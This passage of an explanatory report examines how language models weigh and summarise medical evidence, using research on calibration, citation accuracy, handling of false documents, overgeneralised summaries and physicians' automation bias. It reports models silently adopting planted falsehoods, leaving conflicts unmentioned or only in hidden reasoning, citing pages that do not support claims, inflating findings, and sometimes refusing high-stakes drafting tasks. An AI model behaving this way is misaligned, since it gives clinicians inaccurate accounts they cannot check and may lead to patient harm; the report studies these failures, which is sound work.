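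The Cochrane reviewers concluded "uncertain effect". They noted that the interval for all infections was also wide and that many schools had supplied no PCR data for staff, neither of which DeepSeek V3 mentioned. Only 76% of the schools using isolation and 83% of those using daily tests had supplied these data. If the schools that supplied no data had more infections than the rest, the comparison could be misleading.

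The ophthalmologist could easily run into the same mistake. A small clinic study might find no significant difference in sight loss between patients examined every year and those examined every two years because hardly anyone in either group lost any sight. If a model reported this as "no difference", the longer interval would sound safe even though the study was too small to establish that.

DeepSeek V3 sometimes avoided this mistake. The only source for another question, about a serious bowel disease in newborns, was a study of 87 infants with two cases in one group and none in the other. DeepSeek V3 noted the small sample and was the only one of the 24 models to answer correctly, with "uncertain effect". But DeepSeek V3 could also be too cautious. When three trials of a heart device found no significant effect on strokes in their main analyses, it answered "uncertain effect" because secondary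 analyses in one trial suggested a benefit. The reviewers had concluded that there was no difference, and 16 of the models agreed. So a model that answered "uncertain" more often would correct some mistakes and introduce others.

Even on questions with a single source, where there were no studies to combine, no model reached 60%. One of these questions concerned a trial that gave people with Parkinson's disease either the stimulant methylphenidate or a placebo. Fatigue fell significantly in the methylphenidate group but not in the placebo group, so DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But the placebo group also improved, though by less, and the reviewers found no difference when they compared the two groups directly. All 24 models got this question wrong. The paper had compared each group with its own starting point, and DeepSeek V3 repeated that comparison uncritically.

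### What a score of 62% leaves open

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak findings. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the sources agreed with the review's conclusion and only 41% when none did. One would expect this pattern if experts rejected what the sources claimed and the model didn't.

The pattern has other possible causes, though. The researchers counted a source as agreeing with the review if DeepSeek V3 itself, given the question and only that source, reached the same answer as the review. When a question has only one source, this is nearly the same as the test itself, so the model is bound to score higher where the source was counted as agreeing.

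A correct conclusion can also differ from what every source reports, even when the sources are sound. Suppose three equally precise trials each find an 18% lower risk, with an interval from 35% lower to 4% higher. None is statistically significant, so someone reading any one trial might answer "no difference". A meta-analysis of the three gives the same 18% reduction with a narrower interval, from 29% to 6% lower, so the answer becomes "lower". A model that counted how many trials had found an effect would get this wrong, however sceptical it was. Polzak and colleagues found no clear attempt to pool results in several of the DeepSeek V3 answers they examined, so some of that model's errors may be of this kind.

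Models also did worse when the reviewers themselves rated the evidence as less certain, which is a better reason to suspect that models lack scepticism. Those ratings don't depend on DeepSeek V3, and the pattern remained when a prompt told models to grade each study first. But "uncertain effect" is usually the right answer when evidence is weak, and the models avoided that answer, so this result doesn't fully show whether they appraised the studies poorly or were reluctant to express doubt.

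The test may also underestimate the models. They had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles. For the rest, they had just the abstract, which often omits the details that lead reviewers to distrust a study. The standard prompt listed the five permitted answers without defining them. The researchers recorded a review's finding of "no significant difference" as "no difference", although such a finding can also mean that the evidence is inconclusive. They also marked one correct answer from DeepSeek V3 as wrong because the model had put asterisks around the word.

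Most importantly, nobody gave the same test to people. Doctors choosing one of five answers from a few abstracts would probably miss some of the reviewers' conclusions too, and the decision to delegate should depend on how the models compare with those doctors. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems on sale in late 2026.

### How far each result should move a probability

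The best evidence on newer models comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents EDB-Bio, a test built from published data on genetic variants linked to human traits, genes that cancer cells need to grow, and drugs that change gene activity in cancer cells. Most of the researchers work at Edison Scientific, which develops AI for research.

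Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers compare that estimate with the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which the model hasn't seen. They chose the hypotheses so that half were true.

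They measured two different abilities. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a model gives a random true hypothesis a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score measures how close the probabilities themselves are to the truth:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

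| Subject | Opus 5: AUROC | Opus 5: Brier | GPT-5.6 Sol: AUROC | GPT-5.6 Sol: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but on average their probabilities were further from the truth than a constant 50% would have been. Opus 5 did better than a constant 50% on genetic variants, but neither model did so in any other subject.

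A model can rank hypotheses well and still score badly if its probabilities are too low. Suppose it gives every true hypothesis 20% and every false one 5%, and there are equal numbers of each. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its Brier score is 0.32 because it is off by 0.8 on the true hypotheses and by 0.05 on the false ones. The tested models made a milder version of this mistake. At a given stated probability, more hypotheses were true than the models had predicted.

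Low probabilities might be reasonable outside the test. In the original data, only about 9% of drug measurements were significant, and about 10% of the gene and cell combinations showed that the cells needed the gene. Someone who knew this and always answered 10% would be nearly right about the rate in the original data, but would get a Brier score of 0.41 on a test where half the hypotheses are true. Opus 5 did well on genetic variants, where the catalogue contains mostly positive findings. So the poor Brier scores may partly reflect a sensible starting assumption that didn't fit the test. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because telling the models to assume that half the hypotheses were true improved their probabilities only modestly and made their rankings worse.

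Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured how much each new result changed a model's probability, using a measure that doesn't depend on its starting probability. They expressed each change in the odds as a Bayes factor, then checked how much likelier the hypotheses turned out to be after updates of that size. They summarised the comparison as a slope on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means that the updates were the right size on average. A slope of 0.5 means that one result moves the model as far as two independent results of that strength should.

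Every model had a slope below 1, meaning it updated more than the evidence justified. Qwen3, a small open-weight model, had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning, which means it treated one result as if it were about eight. The slopes of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between that and 0.89, the slope of a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on such questions.

The measure probably exaggerates how much models overreact. A model given the same evidence twice may answer 40% one time and 55% the other. The researchers asked only once at each step, so some of the changes they recorded were random variation, which looks like overreaction because it is unrelated to the truth. They acknowledge this bias, but the published slopes don't correct for it.

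On average, the models correctly raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. They were worse at judging how relevant a result was. On questions about drugs and gene activity, all the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way, which biologists had ranked as fairly relevant. Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across all genes than to measurements of the gene in question.

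Qwen3 also had trouble with conflicting results. When given a supporting and a contrary result together, it should have multiplied its odds by the product of the two separate Bayes factors. Without reasoning, its update was off by a factor of nearly six. The ophthalmologist's ten sources conflict in the same way, though a stronger model may handle them better.

### Where the errors come from

These experiments suggest that appraising studies and weighing them are separate difficulties for models. The risk-of-bias experiments asked only for appraisal, and the models still disagreed with experts about what a known fact implied. EDB-Bio needed hardly any appraisal, because every result came as a short summary in a standard format and there were no badly run studies to detect. The models still updated too much. Improving only one of these skills would therefore not guarantee a good synthesis.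 MedEvidence requires both, so its scores alone can't show which one failed.

The two errors could compound in the ophthalmologist's case. Suppose a clinic study has an even chance of being sound and should therefore multiply the odds by 1.8, raising a probability of 50% to 65%. A model that accounts for the doubt about the study's method but has a slope of 0.5 would multiply the odds by 3.3, raising the probability to 77%. A model with the same slope that ignored the doubt would start from a Bayes factor of 10 and multiply the odds by 100, raising the probability to 99%.

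EDB-Bio also suggests that a model's ranking may be more useful than its percentages, although research on cancer cells is very different from decisions in an eye clinic. If the ophthalmologist asked which of several groups of patients could most safely wait two years, the model's ranking might help. But to decide whether even the safest group should wait, she needs to know how safe waiting would be for them, and a stated probability of 85% would be poor evidence of that.

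## What the answer leaves out

A model that weighs studies badly does less harm if its answer lets the reader find the mistake. The ophthalmologist can't see how the model weighed the studies, so she has to judge the weighing from the answer. To do that, she needs to know where the sources disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training, which source supports each claim, what limitations the studies had, and how likely the conclusion is to be right.

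A list of links gives her little of this. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates the question of whether a source exists and supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. To judge whether a source is adequate, she would also need each study's design, date and patient group.

### Conflicts that never reach the reader

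Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested whether models tell the user when a document contradicts what the models learned in training. The researchers, from Faculty AI, took 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept the 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that each of the five models in the study got right at least 80% of the time without help, so a model that later followed a false document could usually answer the question correctly without it.

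Another language model then wrote up each wrong answer as established fact in three styles: a short social media post, an encyclopaedia-style article with references, and a formal paper. The researchers put each document after a request with either low or high stakes.

One question concerned an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. These signs suggest that blood is collecting around the heart, and the correct treatment is to drain it with a needle. The false documents recommended draining the space around the lungs instead, and the article explained away the patient's normal breath sounds, which count against that treatment. The user wanted help expanding personal study notes in the low-stakes version and was updating an emergency department's trauma protocol in the high-stakes version.

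Before trying these requests, Luo and colleagues ran a simpler multiple-choice test, using questions from their own set and two older collections. Each model read a false passage, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. The models usually chose the passage's answer, except in one older collection where the claims were plainly absurd. The psychology passages misled the models most often and prompted the fewest warnings.

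The most common failure was silent adoption, Luo and colleagues' term for when a model follows the false document without registering a conflict. In flagged adoption, the model points out the conflict but still follows the document, which Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B did most visibly. Flagged adoption is much safer for the ophthalmologist because the warning gives her a reason to look further.

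Sometimes the warning appeared only in the model's reasoning, which chat products often hide by default. The conflict came up substantially more often in the reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro, than in the justifications they gave the user. For Claude Sonnet 5, it came up more often in the justification. When an answer contains no warning, a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model failed to detect the conflict or detected it and left it out.

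The multiple-choice test may overstate how readily models believe false documents. The prompt gave a passage followed by a question, as in a reading-comprehension exam, and didn't specify whether to answer from the passage or from general knowledge, so a model could reasonably choose the passage's answer without believing it. That doesn't excuse failing to point out the error, since a model can answer from the passage and add that the passage is wrong.

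### Correcting and refusing

The realistic requests avoid this ambiguity, because nobody wants a false claim about treatment in a hospital protocol. On these requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any of the other four models. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it went ahead.

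A refusal keeps the error out of the protocol but may leave the user without a draft. A correction produces a usable draft, but it helps only if the user notices what has changed. The two habits also overlap. The researchers read 74 refusals and found that only nine gave the user nothing. About 60% arose from doubts about clinical accuracy, and some included a corrected draft, which is close to what GPT-5.4 did.

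Luo and colleagues expected a well-behaved model to be more cautious with health than with economics, with articles than with casual posts, and with high stakes than with low ones. None of the five models fully met this standard. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 did fewer of the high-stakes tasks than of the low-stakes ones, and higher stakes made little difference to how often models flagged the conflict. So a user who says a document is for an emergency department can't count on getting more warnings.

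Luo and colleagues' expectation about style is open to dispute. They want models to trust a referenced article less than a social media post, because a convincing falsehood is more dangerous, but a careful reader normally does the opposite. Only Sonnet 5 clearly became more reluctant as the documents became more formal. It may have been reacting to their content, since longer documents contain more claims to object to. In the stabbing example, the post has 120 words and the article has 581. Across the models, more formal documents also led to answers that were less clear about which claims came from the document and which came from the model, a problem for anyone who uploads journal papers.

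The models were best at flagging the falsehoods a person would most likely catch. They flagged nearly all the documents rated impossible but only about a quarter of those rated fully plausible. However, the same five models produced the ratings, and the top rating meant that a document agreed with established knowledge. A model that misses an error when rating a document will probably also miss it when using the document, so part of this pattern results from how plausibility was measured.

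Claude Opus 4.8, another language model, graded the answers. It occasionally recorded that a model had warned about a document that was based on the correct answer, either because the model had raised a false alarm or because the document contained some other mistake. The models had no standing instructions about conflicts, so the results show their default behaviour. A user who asks a model to list disagreements may see more of them.

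### Citations that don't support the sentence

A citation should let the ophthalmologist check a claim, but it can reassure her even if she never opens it. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations raised users' trust.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often citations in model-written reports can be trusted. The researchers, from the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had 14 models write research reports answering questions from a set of 130. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the page it cited. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

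| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Links in GPT-5.4's reports almost always lead to a working page on the right subject, but about half the time the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

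These figures probably make the citations look worse than they are. The judge failed a citation even when its support was only uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had none, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. A claim whose citation failed may still have support elsewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial share of claims, and that pages the model had retrieved but never cited supported some. Claims that none of these pages supported were less accurate than the rest.

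Commercial products have also scored much higher on a different test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's research tool and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own research agent, so the difference may come from the software around the model as well as the scoring.

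Letting the models search more made their citations less likely to support their claims. With at most two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported its claims. This fell to 46% with up to ten calls and 17% with up to 150. For Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% at the lowest limit to 58% at the highest. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but an agent limited to two calls may also write a simpler report whose claims are easier to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

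Asking for a revision can also remove citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research tool lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations when it revised its own reports. If the ophthalmologist asks for a clearer version, the second draft may read better but be harder to check.

The best-known medical figures are older and come from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources didn't fully support 50 to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers weren't fully supported.

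Those last two numbers suggest that unsupported statements tend to occur in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless they were very short, its unsupported statements must have been concentrated in fewer answers than chance would produce. One bad citation is therefore a reason to distrust the others in the same answer.

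### Findings that grow in the summary

A sentence can cite the right study and still claim more than the study found. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, changed a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

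One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and added the claim about safety.

The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The last column gives the results when the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

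| Model | Generalised: simple request | Generalised: told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have triggered it, but they didn't test this. A more specific request, such as to keep the past tense and state who took part, would address the problem more directly.

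Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with expert-written summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians. The experts did better, as the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the model summaries. The comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not Claude, which stayed closest to the original abstracts.

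Some of the changes the researchers counted would not mislead a doctor. In one example, "was associated" became "is associated", and few readers would treat a patient differently as a result. The rates therefore mix trivial changes with serious ones. They also describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced.

When an answer leaves out details, readers have to fill them in, and they may do so differently. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" doesn't specify how many patients benefit or by how much. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, report that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently.

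### Stated confidence

A reader also needs to know how much to trust the conclusion. Clark and colleagues warn that models can be so neutral that they hide how much support each position has. A paragraph that gives equal space to the ophthalmologist's clinic studies and the four larger studies would sound cautious but still be misleading.

Asking for a number helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions they were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions asked about invented people or places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or details blacked out of a supplied document. After each answer, the researchers asked the model how confident it was.

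| Model | Declined or hedged | Gave a false answer without hedging | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 14 points |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 42 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 74 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 37 points |

The last column covers only answers given without hedging. Haiku hedged more often than any other model, but its stated confidence in its unhedged answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. So the ophthalmologist can't assume that because a model is often cautious, its "90% confident" answers are right 90% of the time.

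The models did best on the blacked-out documents, which are the most like her task. That is some reassurance that a model will flag when a paper doesn't report the figure she wants. But the questions were deliberately difficult, and the researchers turned off web search and extended reasoning. Their automatic scoring also made the differences between models look larger than human grading did.

### Vague words and hidden value judgements

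The ophthalmologist asked whether she could "safely" examine her patients every two years. Suppose the evidence showed that, for every 1,000 patients, the change would save 500 examinations a year and cause one more person to lose their sight over ten years. Some doctors and patients would accept that and others wouldn't, and no study can settle their disagreement. If the model answers that the longer interval is safe, its answer depends on a level of acceptable harm that it doesn't state.

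*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model gives one meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones. A term can be ambiguous because it has distinct meanings, as when "harm" could be physical or financial. It can also be vague because it has no clear boundary. Doctors could disagree, for example, about how early "early, stable disease" must be and how long it must have been stable. A model that sorts every patient into "stable" or "unstable" hides the borderline cases, which most need a doctor's judgement.

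A model can replace the user's criteria with its own and present the result as neutral. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling" when the criteria involve value judgments. An employer who asks for the most "qualified" applicants gets a ranked list that depends on someone's view of what counts as a qualification. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", a phrase in a state law that people could interpret more or less strictly.

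People also decide what vague terms mean, and a model that asked about every word would be useless. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, but argue that guideline panels and courts normally make these decisions through procedures that others can contest. A model also applies the same unexplained choice to everyone who asks. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often models make such choices or how often the choices change a decision. The problem is easy to fix in a written synthesis, though, because one sentence can state the definition.

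### The same answer in a checkable form

Here is an invented example of how a model might answer the ophthalmologist. All the study details are made up.

**Illustration, opaque version**

> Recent evidence supports two-yearly screening for patients with early, stable retinopathy who take newer diabetes drugs. The longer interval is safe and reduces the burden on clinics. (Six links follow.)

**Illustration, checkable version**

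> The evidence does not support changing to a two-year interval. The search found ten documents but only seven studies, because the press release, news story and blog post all repeat one conference abstract. That abstract and two single-clinic studies favour the longer interval. The abstract gives too little detail to judge its method. The clinic studies followed 90 and 140 patients for 18 months and recorded no loss of sight (page 4 of each paper), but with so few patients, the true rate could be as high as 13 in 1,000. The four larger studies found more sight loss with the longer interval. Most of their patients took older drugs, so the difference may be smaller for your patients. This answer assumes that "safe" means no more than one extra patient in 1,000 losing their sight over two years, a limit that does not come from the studies. Confidence in the conclusion is moderate, because no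 large study covers patients on the newer drugs.

The second version could still be wrong, but the ophthalmologist can check the numbers on page 4 of the clinic papers and replace the definition of "safe" with her own.

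## How professionals come to act on a poor synthesis

The ophthalmologist benefits from a checkable answer only if she questions it, and a tidy summary of ten sources might reassure her enough that she doesn't. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny one would give a person's. Researchers measure it by planting errors in a model's advice and observing how professionals respond.

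### Physicians given planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half to receive error-free recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

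Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on some cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the gap on the other cases was about 28 points.

The trial's report attributes the drop to automation bias, but the design doesn't establish how much of the drop that bias caused. On the three altered cases, one group had correct advice and the other had wrong advice. Suppose physicians working alone would score 75% on these cases and correct advice would raise that to 90%. A group that ignored the wrong advice completely would still score 15 points below the other group, because it lacked the correct advice. A third group working without the model would have separated the effect of wrong advice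 from the effect of lacking correct advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again made three of the recommendations wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these signals, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

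The signals may have made physicians more wary of bad advice, more willing to accept good advice, or both, and an average over all six cases can't show which. The method also works only if the rating models don't make the same error. They can probably detect deliberate mistakes in a diagnosis more easily than the error in a synthesis that counts a press release as a separate study, because many models give repeated claims more weight.

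### Doubting advice and following it anyway

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, that compared how much participants trusted a recommendation with whether they accepted it. Each participant judged 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written with GPT-4. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the correct ones.

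Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted the wrong ones half the time. After every case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly, so they had plenty of evidence that the tool was unreliable.

A pilot like this can't provide a reliable error rate for clinics. The participants came from an online panel that didn't verify their credentials, and few real tools are wrong more than half the time. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. The gap between trust and acceptance still matters because professionals often describe their caution as a safeguard. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, most trainee general practitioners insisted that the decision remained theirs. Three acknowledged a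 case in which a model's output had come close to strongly influencing them.

A physician who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, designed their experiment to distinguish this from following the model. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions only in a random subset.

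When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. More than two-thirds of the apparent deference would have happened anyway, because the cases were difficult and misled both physicians and software. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Choudhury and colleagues' 50% probably also includes some agreement that would have happened anyway.

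The assistant also helped. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though those with it took about 11% longer. The physicians working alone couldn't look anything up, which makes the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

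### Citations that look supportive

None of these trials tested what happens when a professional can read the evidence behind the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe a dermatology assistant they built, called CORA. It answers from guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages it cites. The version they tested on people used Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight Meta model from 2025.

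Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, at first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. After that, they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The physicians' view of the citations was closely tied to whether they gave way when they and CORA disagreed.

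| The physician's view of the citations | Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom right figure is the best evidence here that professionals can resist bad advice. When they looked at the passages and found no support for CORA's mistake, they almost always kept their correct answer. But they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a passage seemed to support the mistake.

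These numbers are small, and the interval around the 35% runs from 17 to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already unsure of their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in the passages and to switch. Bad advice also doesn't explain all of the changes. Only 17 of the 23 abandoned answers were on questions that CORA got wrong, and in the other six cases a physician dropped a correct answer that CORA shared.

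Relying on the citations was generally reasonable. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 66% of the others. Cases where only CORA was right also far outnumbered cases where only the physician was. On other kinds of question, supportive-looking citations could do more harm than good. At the rates in the table's first row, this would happen once cases where only the physician was right outnumbered cases where only the model was right by about 1.2 to 1. That ratio is plausible when a specialist asks a model to weigh conflicting studies in her own field.

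Chanda and colleagues reason that if CORA's answer was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported it. This makes sense for exam questions answered from a standard textbook, but an unsound clinic study can support a wrong answer about how often to examine patients. The physicians in this experiment also didn't see the names of the guidelines or textbook the passages came from, and a well-known journal's name might make a weak study even more persuasive.

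### Length, format and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o had given to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models were often unsure, so only 50 to 63% of the answers were correct.

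People who read the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Their estimates improved when the researchers had the model open with wording that matched its confidence, measured from the probability it gave its own answer. But most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so the experiments show how people judge an answer when they have little besides its wording to judge it by.

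Spending more time on an answer may not help such readers much. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a correlation of only 0.1 between the time people spent judging claims and the accuracy of their judgements. When people had retrieved passages or a model's explanation to help them, their confidence in wrong judgements averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Length alone seems to sway specialists less. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists, assigned at random, worked either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: plain answers averaging 63 words, step-by-step explanations averaging 189, or ranked lists of five possible diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis about 30% of the time with either the plain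 answers or the step-by-step explanations, and 80% of the time with the ranked lists.

The list of possible diagnoses may have been persuasive because it looks like a doctor's own differential diagnosis. A radiologist who sees four alternatives may feel that someone has already considered them. A synthesis that lists arguments on both sides before reaching a conclusion could have a similar effect. However, the comparison between formats is rough, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format.

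Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, the best result of the three formats. Part of the gain came from the model's higher accuracy in this format. It was right on 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a plain answer and 65% for the first item on its lists. One analysis that adjusted for these differences still favoured the explanations. Another, limited to cases the model got consistently right or consistently wrong, found no significant benefit from the explanations. An explanation may help a specialist find an error, but this experiment doesn't show how often.

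### Experts and novices

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
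|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as beginners to answer correctly, but they still answered incorrectly more than half the time. Each suggestion was a single category with no explanation, so fluent writing can't explain their influence.

Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice from AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice reached wrong diagnoses more often. A warning that makes everyone more sceptical might therefore help trainees but make consultants' decisions worse.

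An ophthalmologist reading about retinopathy knows the subject, but judging whether a model weighed ten papers properly takes other skills, which she may have practised less. Making that judgement is also more work than looking at a mammogram again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check.

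Professionals may not learn from practice that a tool is faulty. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw how each patient responded, which was enough to work out that the labels meant nothing, but the researchers conclude that doctors "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The ophthalmologist would get far less feedback than these physicians did, and much later.

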